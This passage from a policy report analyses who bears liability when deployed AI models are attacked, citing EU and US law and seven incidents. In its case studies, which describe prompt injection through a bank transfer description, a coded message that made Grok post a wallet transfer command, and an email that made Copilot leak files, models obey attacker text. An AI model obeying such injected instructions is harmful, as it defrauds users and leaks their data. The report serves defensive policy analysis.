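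Timing could cause another dispute. A tool that goes on sale in 2027 may contain a model released in November 2026. The new directive would cover the tool, but the model's developer might argue that the old rules still govern the model. Some developers of open models are outside the directive because it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A maker that builds such a model into a commercial tool is still liable for the tool.

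#### Who recovers from whom

If both the maker and the developer are liable, Article 12 lets the patient claim the full amount from either company. Article 15 prevents either company from using a contract to limit what it owes the patient. Whichever company pays can seek a contribution from the other under Article 14. National law governs that claim, and the contract between the two companies may affect it.

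Suppose the maker pays the developer €60,000 a year in fees and a court awards the patient €900,000. If the patient sues the maker, the standard cap lets the maker recover at most €60,000 from the developer, leaving it to pay €840,000. The exclusion of indirect losses might rule out even that €60,000. If the patient sues the developer instead, the indemnity lets the developer claim all €900,000 from the maker. Either way, the maker bears at least 93% of the award if the clauses are enforceable.

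The product maker can argue that these indemnities and liability caps don't always apply. Anthropic's indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of law. Failing to provide information that the AI Act requires might count as such a violation. The cap in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement doesn't limit OpenAI's liability for its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

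Article 12 of the directive expressly allows a product maker to waive its right to recover from a supplier of defective software if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. The maker could also argue that this permission would be pointless if large suppliers could obtain the same waiver. The developer could answer that the directive leaves recovery between companies to national law and forbids contractual limits only on liability to the injured person. The text doesn't settle whether large suppliers can obtain the waiver, so courts in different countries may disagree.

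The directive compensates only natural persons, so the hospital would have to recover its own losses, such as the cost of extra treatment or an investigation, under its contract with the maker. If that contract doesn't cap liability, the maker could owe the hospital more than it can recover from the developer.

### The position in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and no federal statute settles how it applies to general models. A weakness that nobody has exploited is rarely enough for a claim. After the 2015 Jeep attack, owners whose cars had not been attacked sued the manufacturer for selling vulnerable cars. In *Flynn v. FCA US*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that they had not shown the injury they needed to sue.

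*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the case closest to the relationship between developer and product maker. A mother claimed that a chatbot app had contributed to her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because the mother alleged that Google had substantially participated in building its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the decision.

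The decision reflects an established rule in many states. A component's supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier takes a substantial part in integrating it and the integration makes the product defective. A developer that only provides access to an API can argue that neither condition applies. If the developer helps the referral tool's maker design prompts and filters, the tool may become safer, but the developer becomes easier to sue when an attack succeeds.

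## Cases in which deployers relied on protection the model lacked

Courts have settled few disputes about attacks on general models, but several products have failed in public, and seven cases left enough of a record to compare. Five were deliberate attacks. In the other two, the software failed without anyone trying to deceive it. Such failures can show how warnings and test results get lost between companies, but not how well a product resists attack.

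Four questions apply to each case: what the developer had said about the model, what the product maker or deployer assumed, what failed, and who bore the consequences. The first is often the hardest to answer because product makers don't always disclose whose model they use.

Of the seven cases, three come from medicine and two from finance, though one of the finance cases involved a cryptocurrency service rather than a bank. The other two concern an office assistant and a car dealer's website. No public case of this kind seems to involve a general model built into a vehicle. The nearest precedent is a 2016 dispute over an ordinary camera system.

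### Deliberate attacks

#### A prescription chatbot in Utah

Doctronic, a New York company, runs a free medical chatbot. Under an agreement signed in October 2025, Utah lets the company's AI renew existing prescriptions for some chronic conditions. In January 2026 Mindgard, an AI security testing firm, attacked Doctronic's public chatbot. Mindgard fed it invented regulatory news, and the chatbot then tripled the usual dose of the painkiller OxyContin and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026).

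Neither Axios nor MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026) names the underlying model, so outsiders can't check what its developer had said about attacks like this. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told MedCity News that the weakness was a known property of language models and that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. The Utah version takes medicines from the patient's records, checks doses against outside databases and can renew only the 190 drugs on a fixed list, which excludes controlled substances. If that description is right, a chatbot that agreed to triple a dose still couldn't issue the prescription. Mindgard replied that it couldn't prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

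The paperwork partly shows what Utah assumed. Doctronic's application, attached to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The study did not cover prescription renewals or test the AI against attackers. The agreement's cybersecurity clause lists measures such as separate test systems and software integrity checks, but not resistance to manipulation through conversation. Utah's AI office told MedCity News that it had known about such risks beforehand and had added several layers of safeguards because of them.

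One of those layers, a doctor's approval of every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, is temporary. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) cites the doctors' approval as the main reason. In the second phase, doctors will review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in the third they will review only a random sample. By then, most of the protection against a manipulated renewal will have to come from the drug list and the record checks.

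The Utah Department of Commerce's undated status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions Mindgard's findings but no serious safety incidents. It concludes that the safeguards make harm to "typical users" much less likely. That conclusion does not cover attackers, although Pavelle reasonably doubted that there is much of a black market for statins.

If a renewal harmed a patient, Doctronic would probably have to pay any damages. The agreement makes the company "fully responsible" for operating the system, leaves patients free to sue it, and requires it to hold the two state agencies harmless. The developer of the underlying model is not a party to it. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so the state's agreement has to cover much of what device review might otherwise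 cover.

#### A two-cent transfer to a bank customer

The clearest banking case is also a test. Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an in-app assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security company, Blue41, attacked it by sending a customer €0.02 with an instruction to the model in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the transfer along with the others, followed the instruction and showed a false request to confirm the customer's identity. The request appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention real transactions.

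Bunq had installed filters against prompt injection rather than relying on the model alone. It seems to have assumed that a filter could detect a malicious payment description from its text. The filter caught a crude attempt with high confidence but missed one that resembled ordinary payment text. Vissers and Van hamme argue that such text becomes dangerous only when the assistant combines it with account data and a customer's question, so a filter that checks only the description can't detect the danger. They don't name the model or report what its developer had told the bank.

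Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the limits of filters. But its explanation agrees with the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks also got past filters. One demonstration can't show how often the attack would work.

Bunq changed the assistant, and Blue41 confirmed that the attack no longer succeeded. The bank paid for the repair, and no customer lost money. In a real attack, the customer would have lost money first. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported in November that large US banks have begun warning customers that they could be financially responsible for mistakes by AI agents. A bank would find it harder to argue that the customer is responsible if the false request came from its own assistant.

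#### A wallet that took orders from a chatbot

In May 2026 an attacker took cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot developed by xAI. Bankr, a service that lets people move cryptocurrency by posting commands on the social network X, had automatically created the wallet for Grok's X account. The attacker sent the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer functions, then sent Grok a coded message. This resulted in a public command, which Bankr's bot followed, transferring 3 billion tokens worth between $150,000 and $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

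Bankr had assumed, in effect, that anything Grok posted was an order from the wallet's owner. There is no sign that xAI had promised this or agreed to look after a wallet, and Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered it, as BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports. Decoding a message and replying to it is normal for a chatbot. The reply became harmful because Bankr's software treated it as authority to pay. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives the same explanation and lists approved recipients, spending limits and human confirmation as controls. Ordinary code could enforce the first two whatever the model wrote.

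About 80% of the money was returned. The rest, roughly $30,000 by the lower valuation, was still in dispute when BeInCrypto reported on the incident. Bankr is not a bank, and a regulated bank would normally have had payment limits that this wallet apparently lacked.

#### An email to an office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak private data by sending an employee an email, even if the employee didn't click on anything. Copilot might retrieve the email later while answering a question, follow the instructions in it and send information out of the company. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

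TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft had designed Copilot to follow strict permission rules. These rules determine which documents an employee may see. The employee was entitled to see both an outsider's email and the confidential files, so the rules blocked neither, and they did not control whether text in the email could direct what Copilot did with the files. A customer could easily have mistaken the rules for protection against outsiders.

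Microsoft fixed the flaw without customers having to do anything, and there was no evidence that criminals had used it, according to RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Customers couldn't have done much before the fix because they didn't know about the flaw. About five months passed between the report and the public announcement, and a hospital or bank that used Copilot in that period had no way to measure the risk.

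Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products. Those products all had access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. A product maker can check for that combination without knowing how the model works internally.

#### A car for one dollar

In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, found that its sales chatbot would agree to almost anything. One visitor got it to offer a new Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar. The Decoder reported that another posed as a manager and negotiated the price of a smaller car down from $18,633 to $17,300, with a weekend at a resort included. The chatbot had no connection to any vehicle's controls, so the case is not evidence about attacks on cars.

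Fullpath had built the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot on ChatGPT. Fullpath and the dealer apparently assumed that a model deployed to sell cars would stick to that task and to the dealer's prices. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had promised this. The chatbot also wrote physics code and praised a Ford truck. According to the AI Incident Database, no sale followed and Fullpath quickly restricted the chatbot. The dealer had to take it down, according to DailyAI's *Chevy dealer's chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023), so the harm was some embarrassment and the loss of a sales tool.

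The number of attempts is more instructive than the one-dollar car. The Autopian reported more than 3,000 in a single weekend, after screenshots spread on social media. In the earlier calculation, the maker of the referral tool assumed 100 attack letters a year and therefore accepted a success rate of about 0.05% per letter. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 3,000 independent attempts succeeds is nearly 80%. Most people at the dealer's website were probably playing, and few would write to a hospital for fun. But an estimate based on a quiet year can be many times too low once a working method becomes public.

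### Ordinary failures

#### Invented text in medical notes

OpenAI's Whisper, a speech-to-text model, is narrower than a language model, but many companies build it into their products. According to Mind Matters' *Despite OpenAI's warnings, AI transcription use grows in medicine*, which draws on Associated Press reporting, OpenAI described Whisper as having nearly "human level robustness and accuracy" but warned against using it in "high-risk domains". By "robustness" OpenAI meant coping with accents and background noise, not resisting attacks. Even on ordinary speech, the model sometimes wrote sentences that nobody had said.

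In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues measured how often Whisper invents text, using more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on language disorders. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those were harmful, for example because they added violence or a false claim of authority. The errors were more common in recordings with long pauses. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports a later experiment by Barański and colleagues, in which a newer version of Whisper still produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech.

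By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool that Nabla built on OpenAI's Whisper (Fortune, 2024). Nabla had fine-tuned the model on medical language and assumed that this and its own checks would make the tool suitable for a use that OpenAI had warned against. According to TechYes (2024), a second model compared each statement in the note with the transcript and the patient's context, and Nabla accepted only facts with "definitive proof". But if Whisper invents a sentence, that sentence is already in the transcript, so comparing the note with the transcript may confirm it.

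Nabla also tracks how often clinicians correct their notes, according to Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*. This catches only the errors clinicians notice, so a plausible invented symptom that a tired doctor accepts would count as correct. Nabla said that in nine million medical encounters, users had never reported invented text as a significant issue. That is some reassurance, but it also depends on users noticing the errors.

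The 1% rate can't be applied to the nine million visits because Koenecke and colleagues did not test Nabla's product, and AphasiaBank's speakers may pause more than most patients do. The published accounts don't identify any patient injured by an invented sentence. Clinicians routinely had to check notes that were supposed to save them time, and any error they missed would have affected the patient.

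#### An advertised error rate

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found that its figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals (Texas Attorney General). Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate (Healthcare Dive).

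In this case the product maker made the disputed statement, and the public accounts don't cover what the developer of any underlying model had said. The hospitals had assumed that the advertised rate described what their own staff would see, and they could hardly have checked it. If the rate is per summary, someone would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a single severe error to show with 95% confidence that the claim was true.

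Pieces Technologies paid no money under its settlement with the Texas attorney general, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. It agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. Texas published no corrected error rate, so outsiders still can't tell whether the advertised rate was wrong, or by how much.

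### An older dispute over a car's cameras

In May 2016, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in Florida when the car failed to brake for a truck crossing the road. Autopilot steers and brakes while the driver supervises, and Mobileye supplied its camera-based vision system. The two companies fell out that year over a question that product makers now face with general models, although this case involved no general model and no attack on the car.

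Mobileye said it had not designed its system to handle vehicles crossing from the side, The Drive reported. Its chairman, Amnon Shashua, said Tesla had been "pushing the envelope in terms of safety" (Reuters, *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together*, 2016). The company also claimed to have objected to hands-free driving in talks with Tesla since May 2015, a year before the crash (FenderBender, *Mobileye Warned Tesla About Autopilot*, 2016). Tesla answered that Mobileye had started criticising Autopilot only after learning that Tesla was developing its own vision system (Reuters, *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye*, 2016).

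The driver died, and each company attributed the gap in protection to the other. Both had a commercial interest in their version of events, and the warnings were given in private planning discussions that customers couldn't see. Mobileye also didn't know whether Tesla had modified the system. So even a supplier with a handful of large customers, each in regular contact with its engineers, ended up in a public argument about what its part could do. A model developer with thousands of customers is much further from the finished product.

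### Four causes

The failures have four main causes, though the evidence for some of them is thin.

| Case | Kind | Harm on record | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Attack by researchers | None | Test result taken beyond its scope; warning not passed on |
| Bunq | Attack by researchers | None | Unclear; possibly a test result taken beyond its scope |
| Bankr and Grok | Criminal or hostile attack | About $150,000 taken, most of it returned | Protection nobody had promised |
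| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Attack by researchers | None known | Protection nobody had promised |
| Car dealer's chatbot | Attack by the public | Chatbot offline | Protection nobody had promised |
| Whisper and Nabla | Ordinary failure | No confirmed injury | Warning not followed, and perhaps not passed on |
| Pieces | Ordinary failure, disputed | None established | Possibly a false error rate |

It is hard for outsiders to prove that a product maker didn't read a warning. Nabla may well have read OpenAI's warning and decided that its own checks were good enough. In Mobileye's account of its dispute with Tesla, the carmaker heard a warning and rejected it. A clearer warning would achieve little in such cases. The product maker would need a reason to obey it, such as a contract term or a regulator who asks about it.

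Warnings can also fail to reach the people who need them. Hospitals bought a transcription tool from Nabla, but OpenAI published its advice about high-risk use on its own pages, where a clinician had no reason to look. Warnings sent to a product maker can fail too. Axios reports that Mindgard contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January 2026 and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. Mindgard wrote again to say that the flaws remained, and Doctronic closed that request too. A product maker that wants to learn about attacks needs someone to read such reports, and the model's developer may also need to see them.

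The 99.2% figure in the Utah case is the best example of a test result used beyond its scope. The study may have been sound for urgent care, but Doctronic used it to support a different task, and neither the task nor the figure involved attackers. Bunq is harder to classify because nobody has published how the bank tested its filter. If the tests used only obvious injections, a good score would not have been evidence of protection against subtler ones.

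Three of the five attacks succeeded because the deployer relied on a protection that nobody had promised. Bankr needed Grok not to post anything that looked like an unauthorised payment order, and the dealer needed ChatGPT to refuse a bad deal. Better disclosure by the developer might not have helped, because a developer can't disclose results for a use it hasn't imagined. Only the product maker knew that a chatbot's reply would move money. Writing a threat model before launch would probably have exposed the assumption, at much less cost than the attack.

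If Texas was right, the Pieces case doesn't fit any of the four causes, because the figure itself was wrong and would have misled even readers who applied it only within its scope.

### How far seven cases can be trusted

These cases can't show how often attacks happen, which cause is most common or which sector is worst. They became public because someone had a reason to publish them. Mindgard, Blue41 and Aim Labs are all part of companies that sell AI security, and visitors to the dealer's website posted screenshots because they were funny. Nobody has published the number of comparable products that researchers attacked without success.

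The count also depends on how a case is defined. Community Bank judged a 2026 incident important enough to report to investors. The incident came from staff use of an AI tool that the bank had not approved, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It was a serious financial case involving AI, but a count limited to deployers who relied on a model to resist attack would exclude it, because nobody at the bank had done so.

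The Bunq test and the Copilot flaw are single cases, but each is enough to disprove a general assurance, the first that having a filter is sufficient and the second that permission rules are. The cases also fit the laboratory evidence that protection outside the model matters. The dealer lost no car because no one treated the chatbot's offer as a sale, whereas Bankr's software carried out the transfer at once. This comparison involves only two incidents with very different stakes, so it would be weak evidence without similar results from the experiments.

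The lack of vehicle cases is equally hard to interpret. Carmakers may have kept general models away from safety-critical controls, or attackers may not have tried yet. In any sector, some successful attacks will go unnoticed and never reach a public list.

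## Arguments over where the duty should sit

In several of these cases, ordinary code in the product could have prevented or limited the damage, which is a reason to put the duty to resist attack on the product maker. But only the developer can retrain the model. Campaigners, governments and researchers disagree about which fact should count for more.

### The case for the developer

In October 2022, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, a group of civil society organisations, including the digital rights group Access Now, argued in an open letter that moving every obligation to downstream companies "would make these systems less safe". *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, explains their reasons. Downstream companies usually lack the skills and access to change a model. One general system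 can also underlie several hundred applications that all inherit its failures, so a single upstream repair can help them all.

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that if the law makes a small firm vouch for another company's training and testing, the firm can't honestly comply but may pretend to. Meanwhile, the company that trained the model has no obligations and still collects its fees. They were criticising the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the final Act does give developers some duties. But the makers of most Annex III products still assess themselves, so a firm can still make claims about a model without knowing whether they are true.

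Opponents of an upstream duty point out that a developer can't foresee every use. The developer of the model in the referral tool doesn't know what "urgent" means at a particular hospital or who loses an appointment when the rating is wrong. Supporters can answer that the developer doesn't need to know this to make the model less likely to obey instructions in a document. That is a good answer for prompt injection, which exploits the same tendency in every product, but a weaker one for attacks that depend on the use. No developer can yet promise to stop injection completely either, so even a strict upstream duty would leave product makers with work to do.

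Enforcement is another difficulty. Brown notes that the companies using AI in the UK will probably be based there, while the developers may be beyond the reach of British regulators.

### The case for the product maker

In 2023 the UK government favoured placing the duty downstream. It focused on companies that supply products containing AI, and relied on existing laws and sector regulators because it thought the regulators understood the context best. Even the civil society letter makes part of the same argument. It says downstream companies are best placed to arrange human oversight and do any extra robustness testing, because they are closer to the final use.

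Product law has long put this kind of duty on the company that assembles the product. In *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York case that Brown discusses, a car's wheel collapsed and injured the driver. Another company had made the wheel, but the court held that Buick should have put the car's parts through "ordinary and simple tests". The comparison with AI is limited because Buick could have inspected a wooden wheel, whereas the referral tool's maker can only test a rented model by attacking it, and withstanding simple attacks is weak evidence that a model is robust.

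Critics reply that it is unfair, and often useless, to demand a repair from a firm that can't make it. But a product maker can meet the duty without repairing the model. It can choose another model, remove the tool's ability to book appointments, or decide not to sell the tool. A strict duty might also push developers to improve their models, because product makers would refuse to buy ones they couldn't defend to a regulator. The strength of this pressure depends on how much choice makers have. A hospital supplier with three comparable models available has some influence over developers, but one that depends on a single developer has very little.

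### The case for dividing the duty

A company in the supply chain generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but not the companies further away. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the company's "accountability horizon". Assessing a risk properly requires knowing both how the model was made and how people use it, and often no company knows both. Cobbe and colleagues therefore doubt that rules based on risk management suit these supply chains at all. They also warn against adding up separate test results, since each company may have tested its component against a different kind of attacker.

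System prompts are a newer example. According to *Position is Power* (2025), several companies in a chain can each add a prompt to a model and see only their own. If a software reseller added instructions to the referral tool, neither the reseller nor the original maker could fully explain why a hostile letter had succeeded.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes dividing the duty according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes similar criteria: each company's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. Under either set of criteria, the developer of the referral tool's model would train the model to resist injected instructions and would report how often it fails. The tool's maker would limit the effect of a manipulated rating.

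The criteria are less helpful when they conflict. The developer has the greatest technical capability, but the maker can best foresee a delayed diagnosis. If a safeguard needs both the developer's capability and the maker's foresight, such as a filter trained on realistic hostile letters, the criteria don't settle who must build it.

Dividing a duty can also mean that nobody performs it. Brown cites Widder and Nafus's interviews with 27 AI practitioners, who readily acknowledged harms from their work but thought that dealing with them was someone else's job, usually elsewhere in the supply chain. Rules that divide the duty can reduce this danger by giving each company named tasks and making one company answerable to the regulator for the finished product. They can also require developers to check who their customers are and what those customers are building, which Cobbe and colleagues suggest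 as one way to help developers see further along the supply chain.

Requiring information to be shared doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it, as Brown acknowledges. Nabla built a medical product on Whisper despite OpenAI's published warning about high-risk uses. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) calls for more emphasis on monitoring outcomes, which could show whether a warning had any effect. But monitoring works against attacks only if someone notices the manipulation.

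Organisations with a stake tend to place the duty on someone else. Hospital and doctors' groups want technology companies to be responsible, while large developers use their standard contracts to leave most of the cost with customers. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act kept the duty divided. The developer must help through a written agreement, but the maker of a high-risk product remains responsible for the whole product.

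### Three options for modified models

Williams and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of the policy options, but they cover only what governments should do about firms that modify someone else's model, not firms that use a model as supplied. The line between the two groups is blurred because their examples of modification include prompting a model and connecting it to tools. The referral tool, which has a system prompt and looks up records, could fall on either side.

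| Option | What it could involve | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | Registration, tests of the modified model, incident reports | A regulator can act directly against a risky modification | Covers a very large number of firms, many of them small and without the access to find the risks |
| Regulate upstream developers | Tests of how modifications could raise risk, limits on fine-tuning, checks on customers | Covers few firms, some of which already do this | Developers can't predict every modification and may ban useful ones |
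| Add no new rules | Clearer negligence law, voluntary guidance | Keeps the regime narrow and avoids most new burdens | Courts are slow, and firms can ignore guidance |

The number of firms is a serious problem for the first option. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from just over 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. The second option has a loophole, because a developer barred from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on it. Many upstream controls would also be impractical for models that anyone can download.

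Williams and colleagues recommend that governments combine the options in stages, starting with voluntary guidance. When governments regulate upstream developers, they should require those developers to consider how customers might modify a model and to add safeguards where feasible. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models, and regulate downstream developers only if the earlier steps prove insufficient.

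Even then, a downstream developer would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the developer either had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had other reason to believe that its modification could create an unacceptable risk. It would have to register with an authority and show that the risk was still acceptable or that the developer had reduced it.

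This scheme suits the dangers that Williams and colleagues mainly discuss, such as a customer removing the safeguards that stop a model from helping with biological weapons. It suits the referral tool less well, because the tool's maker creates a new route for attack by connecting the model to incoming letters but changes none of the model's safeguards. Unless the authority considered a manipulated waiting list an unacceptable risk, the maker would have no duties under the scheme. Williams and colleagues' preference for starting upstream therefore only weakly supports putting the duty to resist prompt injection there.

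### Drugs, aircraft and chemicals

Other industries also have to deal with firms that change or reuse someone else's product. Williams and colleagues draw lessons from several of them.

A company that wants to sell a generic drug in the United States must show that it has the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength as the original. A firm that fine-tunes a model could similarly be required to show that the new version does as well as the original on safety tests. This would give these firms a reason to measure how much their fine-tuning weakens resistance to prompt injection. But a generic drug does the same job as the original, whereas a fine-tuned referral tool does a job that the model's developer may never have tested, so matching the original on safety tests would not show that the tool was safe.

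Aviation offers a closer comparison. In the US and the EU, a company that wants to fit new wingtips to an approved aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. It has to show that the whole modified aircraft is safe, not just that the wingtips are well made. Very large changes can require a completely new certificate. A similar rule for AI would require testing the finished referral tool, with its letters, filters and booking system. But the company modifying the aircraft has an advantage over the tool's maker because it starts with a design that a regulator has already approved. The original manufacturer also can't change the aircraft overnight, as a developer can change a hosted model.

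Chemical and food law put more of the duty on suppliers. EU sellers of certain chemicals that can be used in bombs must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. A similar rule for model developers would help against customers who misuse a model, but in prompt injection the attacker is usually not the customer. US makers of food additives must give directions that keep food producers within safe limits. A model developer could similarly state the conditions under which its test results hold, but it can't specify how much hostile text is safe.

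The EU's food tracing rules may be the most useful precedent. Every food business must know who supplied its ingredients and which businesses bought its products, so that authorities can trace contamination in both directions. If AI companies kept similar records, a developer that learned of a new attack could warn every product maker using its model, including those that rent it through a cloud company. Such records would be much harder to keep for models that people can freely download and copy.

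### How a weak rule can lower safety

Another argument for regulating both companies comes from economic theory. In *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari modelled a general developer and a "domain specialist" that adapts its technology. The two agree on how to share the revenue, and then each decides how much to invest in performance. The same researchers added safety and regulation to the model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

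In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The regulator first announces a minimum level for one or both companies, and they agree how to split the revenue. The developer brings safety from zero up to *s*₀, and the specialist then raises it to *s*₁. Their profits are:

developer's profit = δ*rs*₁ − *c*₀*s*₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)*rs*₁ − *c*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. Because costs rise with the square of the investment, each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company invests until another unit would cost as much as it earns:

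*s*₀ = δ*r* ÷ 2*c*₀

*s*₁ = *s*₀ + (1 − δ)*r* ÷ 2*c*₁

The table sets *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ to 1 and splits the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
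| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the second row, the rule makes the product slightly less safe. Without a rule, a developer that cuts its investment gets a less safe product and less revenue. When the rule requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can invest nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. That work costs the specialist 0.49², or about 0.240, against revenue of 0.245, so the specialist still makes a small profit by staying in business.

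The loss of safety can be larger. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone lowers safety to that minimum. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as before. A minimum of 1 raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit.

Regulating both companies gives the same level of safety as the demanding rule, and each company earns more than it would without regulation. An informal promise couldn't achieve this, because the specialist would gain by cutting its investment at the last step. Regulating both lets each rely on the other, which might explain why some companies ask for regulation.

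#### What the result depends on

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum safety requirement for the specialist lowers final safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. Their proof covers one specialist, one measure of safety and costs that rise with the square of the investment. They expect the same result with similar cost functions, and they found the effect in simulations that included performance as well as safety. In their example with a minimum of 0.49, the companies agree on a new revenue split after the regulator announces the rule. Final safety is 0.49, but the developer cuts its investment only slightly, to 0.245, and takes about 88% of the revenue.

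The result also holds only if safer products earn more money. If buyers can't tell how well a product resists attack, neither company gains by investing in resistance. Without regulation, both therefore invest nothing in the model, and a minimum requirement can't reduce that further. Hospitals can hardly measure attack resistance before they buy, so this objection matters for the referral tool.

The tool's maker must also be able to make up for any safety the developer leaves out. Fixed fields and staff checks can do part of this. But if only retraining could stop a particular attack, the maker could not meet its minimum without the developer's help, and the developer would lose its revenue if the maker gave up. The economic model also assumes that the companies share revenue and that everyone obeys a clear numerical rule. Many developers charge by use instead, and Article 15 of the AI Act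 sets no numerical requirement.

The theoretical model is therefore a reason to be careful with low minimum standards that bind only product makers. The AI Act is fairly close to that arrangement for prompt injection, since it binds the maker of a high-risk product but sets no minimum for the AI model inside it. However, the theoretical model is not evidence that the Act has made products less safe.

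### Which fix costs less

One of Brown's principles is to keep the total cost of fixing problems as low as possible. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer can fix a weakness once for €20 million, or each product maker can fix it in its own product for €100,000. Assume for now that both fixes work equally well.

| Product makers | Cost of the developer's fix | Cost if every maker fixes its own product | Cheaper |
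|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €20 million | €10 million | Product makers |
| 200 | €20 million | €20 million | Equal |
| 400 | €20 million | €40 million | Developer |

The answer can change if the developer's fix prevents only part of the harm. Suppose attacks on the 400 products would cause €80 million of harm, and the makers' own fixes would prevent all of it for €40 million. If the developer's €20 million fix prevents 60% of the harm, €32 million of harm remains, bringing the total cost to €52 million. The makers' fixes would then be cheaper. The developer's fix alone would be cheaper only if it prevented more than 75% of the harm.

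Dividing the work between the developer and some product makers can be cheaper still. Suppose the developer fixes the model for €20 million, and all the remaining harm comes from 100 products that let the model act without a human check. If only the makers of those products add their own protection, for €10 million in all, the total is €30 million. This is the economic argument for combining a general duty on developers with stricter duties for makers of dangerous products.

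The company that makes the fix doesn't have to bear its cost. The developer could recover its €20 million by charging each of the 400 makers €50,000, half what each would spend doing the work itself. The makers might not arrange this voluntarily, because each would prefer the others to pay. A legal duty on the developer would solve that problem, and the developer could then include the cost in its prices.

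To use this calculation, a regulator would need to know how many products depend on each model. Without that count, it can't tell whether it is dealing with 100 makers or 400. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the empirical record of which organisations depend on which as relatively underdeveloped.
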